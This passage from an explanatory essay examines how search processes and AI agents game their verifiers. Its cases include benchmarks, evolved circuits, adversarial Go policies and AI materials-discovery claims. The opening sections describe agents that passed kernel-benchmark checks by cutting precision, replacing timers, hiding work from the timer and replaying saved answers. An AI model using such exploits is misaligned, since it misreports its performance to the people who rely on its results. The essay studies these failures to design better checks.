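Sakana AI's researchers later measured the effect of such loopholes in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they removed the tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some of the false speedups were between 50 and 120 times. The lower average still cuts running time by about a third, but it is far below the speedups originally announced. The team also published a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel with several kinds of input.

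AI agents kept exploiting benchmarks after one loophole was closed. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, rejected 589 agent submissions, or 14.5% of the total, as exploits. The four most common kinds of exploit follow.

| Exploit | Submissions | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | The kernel calculates with less precise numbers, then converts the result to the required format |
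| Altered timer | 134 | The code replaces the function that reports the running time |
| Hidden work | 100 | The kernel puts its work in a queue that the timer does not watch |
| Saved answers | 67 | The kernel stores its answers during the correctness test and returns them during the timing |

With hidden work, the kernel does the calculation, but the timer misses it. A graphics processor can handle several queues of work at once, and *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) explains that a simple timer waits only for the main queue. A kernel that puts its work in another queue therefore seems to finish almost immediately. By the time the correctness check looks at the output, the work may be done and the answer correct. Both checks work as designed, but a kernel that is not fast can pass them. *RealisticTritonBench* instead runs each kernel in a setting close to the complete software that would use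 it.

### Checks inside the search and checks afterwards

In most of these cases, the check that failed was part of the search. The search kept the candidates that passed, made varied copies of them and kept the copies that scored best. A single accidental exploit can therefore spread. An error in the check that affects one candidate in a million at the start may affect most candidates by the end.

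A check applied once, after the search has finished, may contain just as many errors as one used during the search, but the candidates haven't been selected for their ability to exploit them. For the same reason, testing NASA's evolved antenna in the chamber at Goddard was a better check than running the original simulator again would have been. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses the same separation to study gaming. The researchers kept back a set of real tasks for evaluating the agents' code, so they could see when the score the agents were improving no longer reflected real performance.

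A final check gradually loses this advantage if people keep going back to it, because it becomes part of the search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it wrongly passes one bad design in 100, and a team responds to every failure by running a new search and submitting the next winner. If all the winners are bad, the chance that at least one of the first 100 will pass is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

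### How many of the passing solutions are real?

Even a check that nobody exploits can let through more failures than successes. In an invented example, a search produces a million candidates, of which 10 are real improvements. The check passes all 10, but it also wrongly passes 1 in 10,000 of the rest, or about 100 ($999{,}990 \times 1/10{,}000$). About 110 candidates pass, and only 9% of them are real improvements.

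In general, if $N$ candidates include $r$ real improvements and the verifier wrongly passes a share $f$ of the others, the share of real ones among those that pass is

$$\frac{r}{r + (N - r)f} .$$

The result depends on how good the verifier is and how rare real improvements are, and they may be very rare. Terence Tao, another member of the AlphaEvolve team, told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in mathematics.

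A second check might pass all the real improvements and wrongly pass 1 in 100 of the others. If its errors are independent of the first verifier's, only about one of the 100 false candidates passes both checks. That leaves eleven candidates, about 91% of them real. But if the second check has the same flaw as the first, all 100 false candidates pass again and the share of real ones is still 9%.

A partly shared flaw is nearly as bad as a fully shared one. Suppose that 20 of the 100 false candidates exploit a flaw in both checks, and that the second check's errors on the other 80 are independent of the first's. About 21 false candidates then pass both checks, and only 32% of all the candidates that pass are real. Almost all the false candidates that remain exploit the shared flaw, so a third check with the same flaw would hardly help.

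These figures assume that the search did not use the first verifier. If the search used it to choose candidates, far more than 100 false ones could pass. They would also tend to rank highest, because a false score can exceed what any real solution could achieve. Someone who checks only the highest-scoring candidate may therefore do worse than someone who picks a passing candidate at random.

### What makes two checks independent

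Two checks may not be independent even if different people wrote them or they use different data. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) added hidden tests with four kinds of input that the models had not seen. After these tests, 453 kernels still seemed faster than PyTorch's own code. Two language models then read each kernel's code, and both flagged the same six. The paper classifies four as hacks and two as legitimate code for inputs of a particular size.

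The hacks relied on features of the benchmark's set-up, such as fixed input dimensions. The hidden tests varied the numbers in the inputs but were not designed to catch such exploits. More tests of the same sort would also have missed them, but a model reviewing the code could detect the hard-coded dimensions.

However, requiring both models to agree was a strict standard. One model flagged another eight kernels that the other did not. Their algebra was wrong but happened to give nearly the right output on the hidden tests. These were probably honest mistakes, but anyone who wanted correct kernels would want to know about them.

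In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and Lynch (2025) found a similar pattern in programming tasks. A language model that judged the solutions was very good at detecting clear cases of hacking, and extra hidden tests improved detection very little. The best second check is therefore often a different type from the first, such as reading a program after running it or measuring an antenna after simulating it.

### A verifier that AlphaEvolve rewrote

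A project at Google combined these precautions when the search was working on the verifier itself. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to prove new results about problems that computers find hard. One of them, MAX-4-CUT, asks how to divide the points of a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between different groups. Finding the best division is hard, so researchers ask how close to it an efficient algorithm can guarantee to get. Nagda and colleagues lowered the known limit from 98.83% of the best possible value to about 98.7%. (Like most results of this type, it assumes that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems with easily checked answers have no efficient method of solution.)

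The proof depends on a gadget, a small network that translates one piece of a problem already known to be hard into a piece of MAX-4-CUT. A better gadget gives a stronger theorem without changing the rest of the proof. AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 points. The obvious way to check it is to try all $4^{19}$ (about 275 billion) ways of putting the points into four groups, which is far too slow for a search that has to score many gadgets.

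The team therefore asked AlphaEvolve to write a faster verifier. This risked the failure they feared most, since an incorrect verifier can be very fast. They ran each new version on artificial networks and had a separate language model judge whether the code was correct. Each check alone let incorrect verifiers through, but human inspection showed that the two together were enough. This is to be expected, because the checks have different weaknesses. The language model may reject code that works only on the artificial networks, and running the code may expose a bug that the model missed.

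The original method was too slow to produce the correct answers for these tests on large networks, so the team got them from earlier verifiers that had already passed. An undetected error in one version could therefore have spread to the next. The final version was 10,000 times as fast as the original method and took about a second for a gadget with 19 points.

*AI as a research partner* (2025) explains that Nagda and colleagues re-checked the final gadgets with the original brute-force program, which goes through every case. This program takes 10,000 times as long as the fast verifier, so checking the largest gadget should take about three hours. That is too slow to repeat throughout the search but reasonable once at the end. An error in the fast verifier could therefore have led the search to a poor gadget or made it miss a better one, but it could not have made the theorem false.

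For another result, they avoided the slow check. They wanted special networks that contain a large set of points with no connections between them. Finding the largest such set can take exponentially long, so they had AlphaEvolve supply a set along with the network. One of its answers was a network of 163 points with a set of 74. A computer can quickly confirm that no two of the 74 are connected, and if a larger set exists, the result only understates the size of the largest set.

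### Does every check need another check?

Someone could object that this leads to an infinite regress. If a verifier can be wrong, a second has to check it, a third has to check the second, and so on forever, so nobody ever verifies anything.

People usually need verification to make the chance of error small enough for their purpose, not to provide the certainty that the objection requires. Independent checks reduce that chance quickly. If each of $k$ checks wrongly passes a share $f$ of the failures, and their errors are independent, all of them together pass only $f^k$. Three such checks that each miss one failure in 100 would together miss one in a million. The weak point of this reply is the assumption of independence, because a flaw that all the checks share sets a minimum error rate, however many checks there are.

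An exhaustive check leaves no untested case for a solution to exploit. For example, a program can run a sorting routine on all 13 orderings of three items, or go through all 275 billion cases for a gadget. A proof checker gives a similar guarantee for infinitely many cases by checking every step of an argument.

An exhaustive check can still contain a bug. In the MAX-4-CUT project, a mistake in the brute-force program might have spread to the fast verifiers, because the team tested them against its answers. But a program that tries every case can be short enough for one person to read and another to rewrite independently, so the chain of checks ends with something people can examine directly. Anyone who doubts the theorem can look for a fault in that program, the computer that ran it, or the human-written proof that connects the gadget to MAX-4-CUT.

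## Solutions that work only where they were tested

Even a bug-free check can leave doubt about the second premise of the sufficiency argument, that a solution which passes verification has reached the intended outcome. Every test uses particular equipment and lasts a limited time, so a solution can do exactly what its designers wanted during the test and then fail on another machine, in a warmer room or against a new opponent.

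### A circuit that suited one chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes evolving a circuit on a real chip, without a simulator. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit can be changed by loading new settings. It had 64 by 64 cells, each able to perform a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours. Thompson let the search use a 10 by 10 corner, whose settings take 1,800 bits to describe.

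The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square-wave tone from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, and a cycle of the waves lasts about 100,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The search began with 50 random configurations and ran for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. Each candidate ran on the chip for five seconds and received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. If $i_t$ is the output voltage added up over burst $t$, the score was proportional to

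$$\left| \, k_1 \sum_{t \in \text{1 kHz}} i_t \; - \; k_2 \sum_{t \in \text{10 kHz}} i_t \, \right| .$$

Thompson adjusted the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, which differ by less than 1%, until a circuit that copied its input to its output scored zero. With equal constants, such circuits scored slightly above zero, and the search got stuck on them.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of the tone. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

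Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed. He fixed cells at a constant output, one after another, and left each one fixed if the circuit performed as well as before. The circuit needed only 32 cells, including some that had no chain of connections to the output. One sent its result to no other cell, yet fixing it made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

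The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the population had been exposed to during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong value a small part of the time. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions, which overstates its sensitivity.

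Popular accounts also say that the circuit worked only on its original chip. Thompson predicted this in the 1997 paper but had not tested it. He had moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit did perform worse on a second chip of the same model.

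Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, got a more drastic result with modern chips. They evolved a circuit that produced pulses at a chosen rate, then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third pulsed at a very different rate. The chips differ enough that a simple oscillator the team designed by hand ran at anything from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz across four of them. Conventional digital designs use a clock so that such differences don't matter, but an evolved circuit without a clock can come to rely on them.

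As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures. Faster equipment should make this quicker. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeats his tone experiment on a modern chip and tries over 130 times as many configurations per second as earlier work of this kind.

### The evolved radio

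In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. The target frequency was 25 kHz. The search could connect ten transistors in any pattern through a board of electronic switches. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based on frequency alone could not guide the search. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, and added a bonus for a steady frequency close to the target.

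Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The signal stayed steady enough during the 2-millisecond measurement to score well, but a longer measurement would have exposed the problem. These circuits never oscillated stably, although people often retell this as a circuit that found a clever way to oscillate.

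More puzzlingly, some of the real oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading such a circuit made it work again with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, Layzell had evolved circuits that used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path for current, and they stopped working when he unplugged it.

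### Robots that spin towards the light

An odd solution can still be robust. The light-seeking robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built often spun towards the lamp instead of steering smoothly like Valentino Braitenberg's classic design. Watson et al. (2002) ran eight of these robots together in a pen of 130 by 200 cm with a lamp in the middle. Four whole numbers from −8 to 7 controlled each robot, so there were $16^4 = 65{,}536$ possible controllers.

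The robots carried out the evolutionary search among themselves. Each broadcast slightly altered copies of its numbers to any robot within a few centimetres. Robots that had frequently reached the lamp broadcast more and accepted less from others. After reaching the lamp, a robot moved to a random place at the edge of the pen and started again.

After 140 minutes, the evolved robots were reaching the lamp more often than robots using the team's best hand-tuned version of Braitenberg's design. Watson et al. put the probability that the evolved controllers were really better at 0.935, which is good evidence but not overwhelming. One likely reason is that the robots checked their light sensors too infrequently for Braitenberg's design to work at full speed.

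The 2002 paper presents the other advantages of spinning, such as coping with differences between robots, as hypotheses. Lehman and colleagues, including Watson, later stated them as findings. The robot experiment's set-up makes these advantages plausible. Thompson's circuits all ran on one chip, so nothing penalised a circuit for relying on that chip. The robots' controllers, however, had to work in one body after another, from random starting points and with seven other robots in the way. A controller that suited only one robot would have had trouble spreading.

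### An event or a capacity

"Reaching the outcome" can mean two things in these cases. An outcome can be an event, something that happens once, such as a plasma that stays stable for two seconds. It can also be a capacity, something the solution can do again whenever someone needs it. Write $O(x, c)$ for the claim that solution $x$ delivers the outcome in conditions $c$, and $c_0$ for the conditions of the test. The event is $O(x, c_0)$. The capacity is

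$$O(x, c) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C,$$

where $C$ is the range of conditions in which people want to use the solution.

The divergence test can give different verdicts under the two readings.

| Solution | Outcome as an event | Outcome as a capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | Reached | Reached on its own chip over about 10°C, but not on every chip of that model |
| Oscillators that stopped with the soldering iron | Reached | Not reached |
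| Evolved radio | Not reached | Not reached |
| Spinning robots | Reached | Reached in that pen, by eight different robots |

When a check of an event is sound, premise 2 is true, because nothing later can undo the event. But engineers nearly always want a capacity, and success under the tested condition, $O(x, c_0)$, does not imply $O(x, c)$ for any other condition $c$. NASA's antenna group narrowed the gap between test and use by measuring the antenna on a mock-up of the satellite. An exhaustive check, like the one for short sorting routines, closes the gap by covering all relevant inputs. Without one, engineers have to test a sample of conditions and generalise.

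### What a clean run of tests supports

Statistics shows how far a sample can go. Suppose that a solution fails with probability $p$ in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, there is 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. For 3,000 trials, that limit is 0.1%. At any higher failure rate, 3,000 trials in a row without a failure would happen less than one time in 20.

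The rule applies only to conditions like those sampled, and it is easy to count the wrong thing as a sample. Thompson's search scored about 250,000 candidates with ten bursts of sound each, or some 2.5 million bursts, all on one chip. For estimating how often the final circuit would fail on other chips, $n$ is therefore 1. The exact formula then gives an upper limit of $1 - 0.05 = 95\%$ on the failure rate, which is almost useless. Even that limit is too low, because the search had selected the circuit to suit that chip. If the circuit passed on ten new chips chosen at random, the limit would fall to 26%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 chips, all of which passed.

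Some circuits also behave normally for a long time and then change abruptly, which a test of a few seconds would almost never catch. Repeating the test doesn't help much if the circuit is reset each time. Analysis can assess this risk without years of testing. In Thompson's circuit, every cycle of the input returns the cells to the same fixed state, so a delayed failure of this kind is very unlikely.

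The $3/n$ rule is least useful when someone chooses the conditions to cause a failure. A situation that occurs once in a billion ordinary trials contributes almost nothing to the average failure rate, but an opponent who knows how to create it can do so every time.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

KataGo, whose analysis later supported AlphaGo's Move 37, plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, purely to beat KataGo.

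An adversary trained by playing a fixed copy of KataGo, whereas KataGo had trained by playing itself. The adversary learned only from its own side of the games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

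The first adversary used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules KataGo was set to use. The team then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

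So the team trained a second adversary against the repaired program. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
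| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

(KataGo had the passing repair only in the first two rows.) When it examines 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but it isn't a practical defence because examining 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

Human amateurs beat both adversaries, which is the clearest sign that the adversaries had found a weakness in KataGo instead of learning to play better Go. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the game records and learned to use the ring attack. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat almost anyone.

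The weakness concerns large rings of stones, so KataGo's opinion of Move 37, which came early in the game, is probably unaffected.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary eventually won none of 50 games against an updated network that examined only 32 positions per move. By the $3/n$ rule, this limits that adversary's chance of winning to about 6%, but it is poor evidence about how the network would do against a different opponent. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against networks with this defence, and it then won 47% of 400 games against the same updated network, even though KataGo now examined 4,096 positions per move.

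Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two more. In one, they alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new adversary before training the next. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which processes small neighbouring patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts directly. They wanted to know whether the usual type of network caused the trouble with rings.

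None of the defences withstood newly trained adversaries. The vision transformer, which played at a professional level, also lost to ring attacks. The table gives results for the other two defences.

| Defence | New adversary's method | Positions per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
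| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |

After nine rounds, KataGo did nearly always beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, and it was harder to attack when it searched more. But the separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much computing power as the defence had. KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings, while a person can learn the general idea and defend against all of them, because the rings in the various attacks differ in ways that hardly matter to a human player.

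Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. Gerald Tesauro had earlier pointed out its risks in games without dice. They think robust Go programs may be possible, but probably only with significant design changes. The newest KataGo network they tested is from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for later ones.

### Gaming or a limit of competence?

Taken literally, the divergence test would count almost every imperfect product as a case of gaming, and the word would lose most of its usefulness. If KataGo's developers wanted a program that beats every weaker player, the test makes its play an exploit, because KataGo met its proxy of winning games against itself but did not reach that outcome. By the same reasoning, a car that passes its safety tests and then won't start in an extreme frost has gamed the tests.

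It makes more sense to ask how a solution got its score. A pupil who can divide by one-digit numbers but not by two-digit ones has part of the ability her teacher wants, while a pupil who has memorised the answers to one worksheet has none of it, even if both get full marks. KataGo is much more like the first pupil, because it wins by playing Go well and its skill carries over to games against people and other programs. The radio circuits are like the second, since they got their score from a signal supplied by computers across the room.

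KataGo's skill arguably includes a shortcut. Whatever it learned about which groups of stones are safe worked in self-play but fails badly for groups that form a ring, so KataGo may have scored well partly because nobody tested it on rings. This blurs the line between gaming and limited competence. But the shortcut is a small part of a very large ability, so "a limit of competence" describes KataGo better than "gaming" does.

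Whether Thompson's circuit is a good solution or an exploit depends on what it is for. Thompson wanted to find out what evolution could do if it was free to use all the physics of a real chip, and the circuit was an excellent answer. For a manufacturer who planned to load the same circuit onto a million chips, it would be an exploit, because part of its score came from the peculiarities of one chip. Similarly, the adversaries beat KataGo, as Wang and colleagues wanted, but taking their wins as proof of skill at Go would be the same mistake as crediting the five-in-a-row program with skill because it won by crashing its opponents.

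The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Layzell could have excluded the radios with a better score, for instance by measuring for longer than 2 milliseconds. KataGo's developers could not improve the score, because winning was already the right thing to reward. They could only change the opponents and positions it learned from, and each change protected it mainly against known attacks.

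## Outcomes that available checks cannot settle

KataGo's developers could at least see when it had lost a game. Some other outcomes take decades to appear, and experts disagree about others even when they look at the same result. In these cases people check the parts they can, and passing those checks guarantees only those parts. This is a third reason to doubt the second premise of the sufficiency argument.

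Suppose the intended outcome is a crystal that can exist, has never been made before and is useful. A solution that satisfies the proxy for this outcome is an exploit if someone shows that the crystal lacks at least one of these properties, and a genuine success if someone shows that it has all three. Otherwise the fair verdict is "not yet shown to be a success", because nobody knows whether the solution reached the outcome.

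### 381,000 predicted crystals

DeepMind's GNoME searched for new inorganic crystals, which are solids whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes one version that started by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated the energy of each candidate. GNoME then calculated the energy of the promising ones with density functional theory, an approximate method from quantum physics, and used the results to train the network for the next round. After six rounds, over 80% of the network's picks were stable according to these calculations, up from under 6% at the start.

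A crystal is stable in this sense if its atoms could not lower their energy by separating into a mixture of other compounds. Write $E(x)$ for the energy per atom of candidate $x$, $E_i$ for that of competing compound $i$, and $\lambda_i$ for the share of the atoms that end up in it. Then

$$\Delta(x) = E(x) - \min_{\lambda} \sum_i \lambda_i E_i ,$$

where the mixture must contain the same elements in the same proportions as the candidate. A negative $\Delta$ means that the candidate beats every mixture.

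GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. When the new structures were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained stable. Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, described these as stable materials that "could power future technologies". But the proxy for stability was a calculated energy, like the simulated gain of an antenna that nobody has built.

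The calculations have some independent support. GNoME started from databases as they stood in March 2021, and 736 of its stable structures match crystals that other scientists have made. This is good evidence that the method often describes real crystals. But chemists tend to attempt compounds they expect they can make, so the matches are weak evidence about the remaining 380,000.

*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) found "scant evidence" of predictions that were credible, novel and useful at once. About 42,000 of the 384,870 entries in the published database (11%) contain radioactive elements, including actinium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium.

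A more common problem is disorder. The predicted compound TbSmSeO₂ has terbium and samarium atoms in separate, regular positions. These elements are so alike that in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random over the same positions, giving the same structure as the known compound La₂SeO₂.

GNoME's energies miss this because they apply at absolute zero. At a higher temperature $T$, random mixing makes a crystal more stable. If two elements share a set of positions equally, the gain is up to

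$$k_B T \ln 2$$

per position, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000°C this is about 76 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). Two atoms in every five of TbSmSeO₂ would share positions, so the gain is about 30 meV per atom. That is plenty when the two elements are nearly interchangeable and keeping them apart saves hardly any energy.

Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random and found a known crystal of the same type for every one. As with a circuit that passes on ten chips, the upper limit on the share of exceptions is still 26%, so up to 100,000 crystals could be of unfamiliar types.

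DeepMind responded in 404 Media's *Google says it discovered millions of new materials with AI* that it stood by all the paper's claims and that scientists had independently made hundreds of the materials. Two years after publication, some critics were calling for a retraction because they thought many of the crystals were duplicates, according to *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases*.

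The most direct way to test a database's predictions is to try to make the compounds it predicts. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 three-element compounds from three other databases that rely on the same kind of calculation. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays.

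| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version or another solid solution | 11 |
| A mixture of other substances | 11 |
| Unresolved | 4 |

Two of the six successes were already in the literature, which the team discovered only in a later, more thorough search. Three, or about one target in eleven, were compounds that nobody had reported. The rate seems to depend heavily on the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one search within a well-understood family of compounds in which 15 of 16 targets formed, and another in which none of 15 did.

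We therefore don't yet know whether GNoME's list as a whole is a success. Hundreds of its entries are real crystals, others almost certainly have the wrong structure, and nobody has tried to make most of them. Trying to make 400 entries chosen at random could change that, because it would give the share that form to within about 5 percentage points ($1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 400} \approx 0.05$). Showing that the compounds are useful would take much longer, since a new compound also has to do some job better than existing materials.

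### A robot laboratory and an ancient pigment

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built the A-Lab to make predicted compounds quickly. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes software that proposes recipes based on published ones, and robot arms that mix powders and heat them. An instrument then scatters X-rays off the product. Each crystal structure produces its own pattern of peaks, so machine-learning models look for the target's pattern in the measurements. An attempt counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the product.

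The team originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

They found errors in 35 of the 36 results they counted as claimed full successes. In 24 cases, there was no evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and chemists already knew a disordered version. In 18 cases, including some of those 24, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly. Five of the compounds were related to Naples yellow, a pigment used by the ancient Egyptians.

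If the magnesium and nickel atoms in Mg₃NiO₄, for example, were ordered as predicted, its diffraction pattern would have a peak at about 21.1 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak, and its other peaks fit a blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years. Leeman and colleagues object that the A-Lab's analysis checked for the target without ruling out known substances that could explain the same pattern. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a later automatic search of the main database of known inorganic crystals, which found close matches for all 43 A-Lab products, including partial successes, in a few seconds.

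The A-Lab team re-analysed the patterns by hand and published an *Author Correction*. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, confirmed 36 of the other 40 successes and declared 4 inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) dates the correction to January 2026 and reports that the group's updated method sends ambiguous results to a human expert.

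The disagreement is partly about what counts as a success. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target, because calculations of this type cannot represent disorder. Leeman and colleagues reply that if only order distinguishes a new compound from a known one, someone has to prove that the new compound is ordered.

Whether the A-Lab succeeded therefore depends on which outcome is being judged. It made 36 of 57 target compounds that were missing from its training data. But many readers took the 2023 paper to mean that it had produced materials new to science, and by that standard most of its products look like exploits, because they passed the X-ray check without being new. That judgment could still change for some of them. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly that it is hard to tell from the pattern whether they are ordered, and a method that distinguishes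 them might show that the predicted crystal did form.

### Are Google's chip layouts better?

Leeman and colleagues could challenge the A-Lab because its X-ray patterns were public. The data behind Google's claims about chip design are not.

A chip contains large blocks, called macros, such as units of memory. Their positions affect the chip's wire length, speed and power use. Google trained a reinforcement learning agent to place these blocks one at a time, with a reward based on quick estimates of wire length and crowding. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, the team said the agent's layouts were better than or comparable to those of human experts and took under six hours to produce.

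Outsiders had trouble checking this. According to Cheng and colleagues' slides on the dispute, Google released code in January 2022, but no dataset and not enough code to reproduce the published results. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested the method as well as they could in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* then added new public test chips and a stronger competing method.

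The rival was simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s. It makes random changes to a layout and keeps every improvement. It also accepts a change that worsens the score by $\delta$ with probability

$$e^{-\delta/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ starts high and gradually falls. Accepting some bad changes early on helps it escape from layouts that no single change can improve. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, concluded from two outside evaluations that Google's method did worse than simulated annealing, human designers and commercial software.

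Google's reply, *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), argues that these evaluations did not test the method as published because the outsiders skipped pre-training, in which the agent practises on other chips first. It also says they used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early and chose test cases unlike modern chips. According to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023), the outsiders had already explained that they could not replicate the pre-training.

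Google's objections are substantial. A method that learns from earlier chips may well do badly without any to learn from, so the outside results don't show whether Google's own version wins or loses.

*Nature*'s involvement has not resolved the question either. The journal flagged concerns about the paper in 2023 and withdrew an accompanying commentary. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports Google's statement that the journal's investigation later found entirely in Google's favour and that the journal removed its warning. Markov said none of the major concerns had been addressed.

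Google also points out that the system, now called AlphaChip, has helped design chips used across its parent company, and that the chipmaker MediaTek has adopted it. This is strong evidence that the layouts work. But the disputed claim is that the chips are better than they would have been with the best alternative, and a finished chip shows only the quality achieved with AlphaChip. NASA's antenna group, by contrast, could compare its antenna with the contractor's because it measured both on the same mock-up.

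Patrick Madden, a chip-design researcher, told Communications of the ACM that if AlphaChip worked, Google could run the public benchmarks itself and astonish everyone. The absence of such results is evidence against AlphaChip only if Google would be more likely to publish them if it had a better method. Google might have other reasons not to publish, such as protecting trade secrets or saving its engineers' time, so the absence is mild evidence at most.

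As of May 2026, nobody could directly compare AlphaChip with its rivals on the original chips because the data are proprietary, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaChip (controversy)*. By the divergence test, AlphaChip succeeds at producing usable layouts, but its superiority has not yet been shown. Running a pre-trained version on the public test chips, with the computing power Google recommends and the same scoring software used for its rivals, could settle whether it is better.

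### Patches that pass the tests

Even for software, which anyone can run, automated tests check only part of what the people who maintain a project want. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug-fixing tasks from real open-source projects. It uses automated tests to decide whether an AI agent's patch (its set of changes to the code) passes. Maintainers also want code that others can read and that doesn't break anything else, so their decision to merge a patch into the project is closer to the intended outcome.

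METR first compared the two standards in 2025, using 18 tasks and one language model, with its own staff reviewing the code. In the follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released in 2024 and 2025, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

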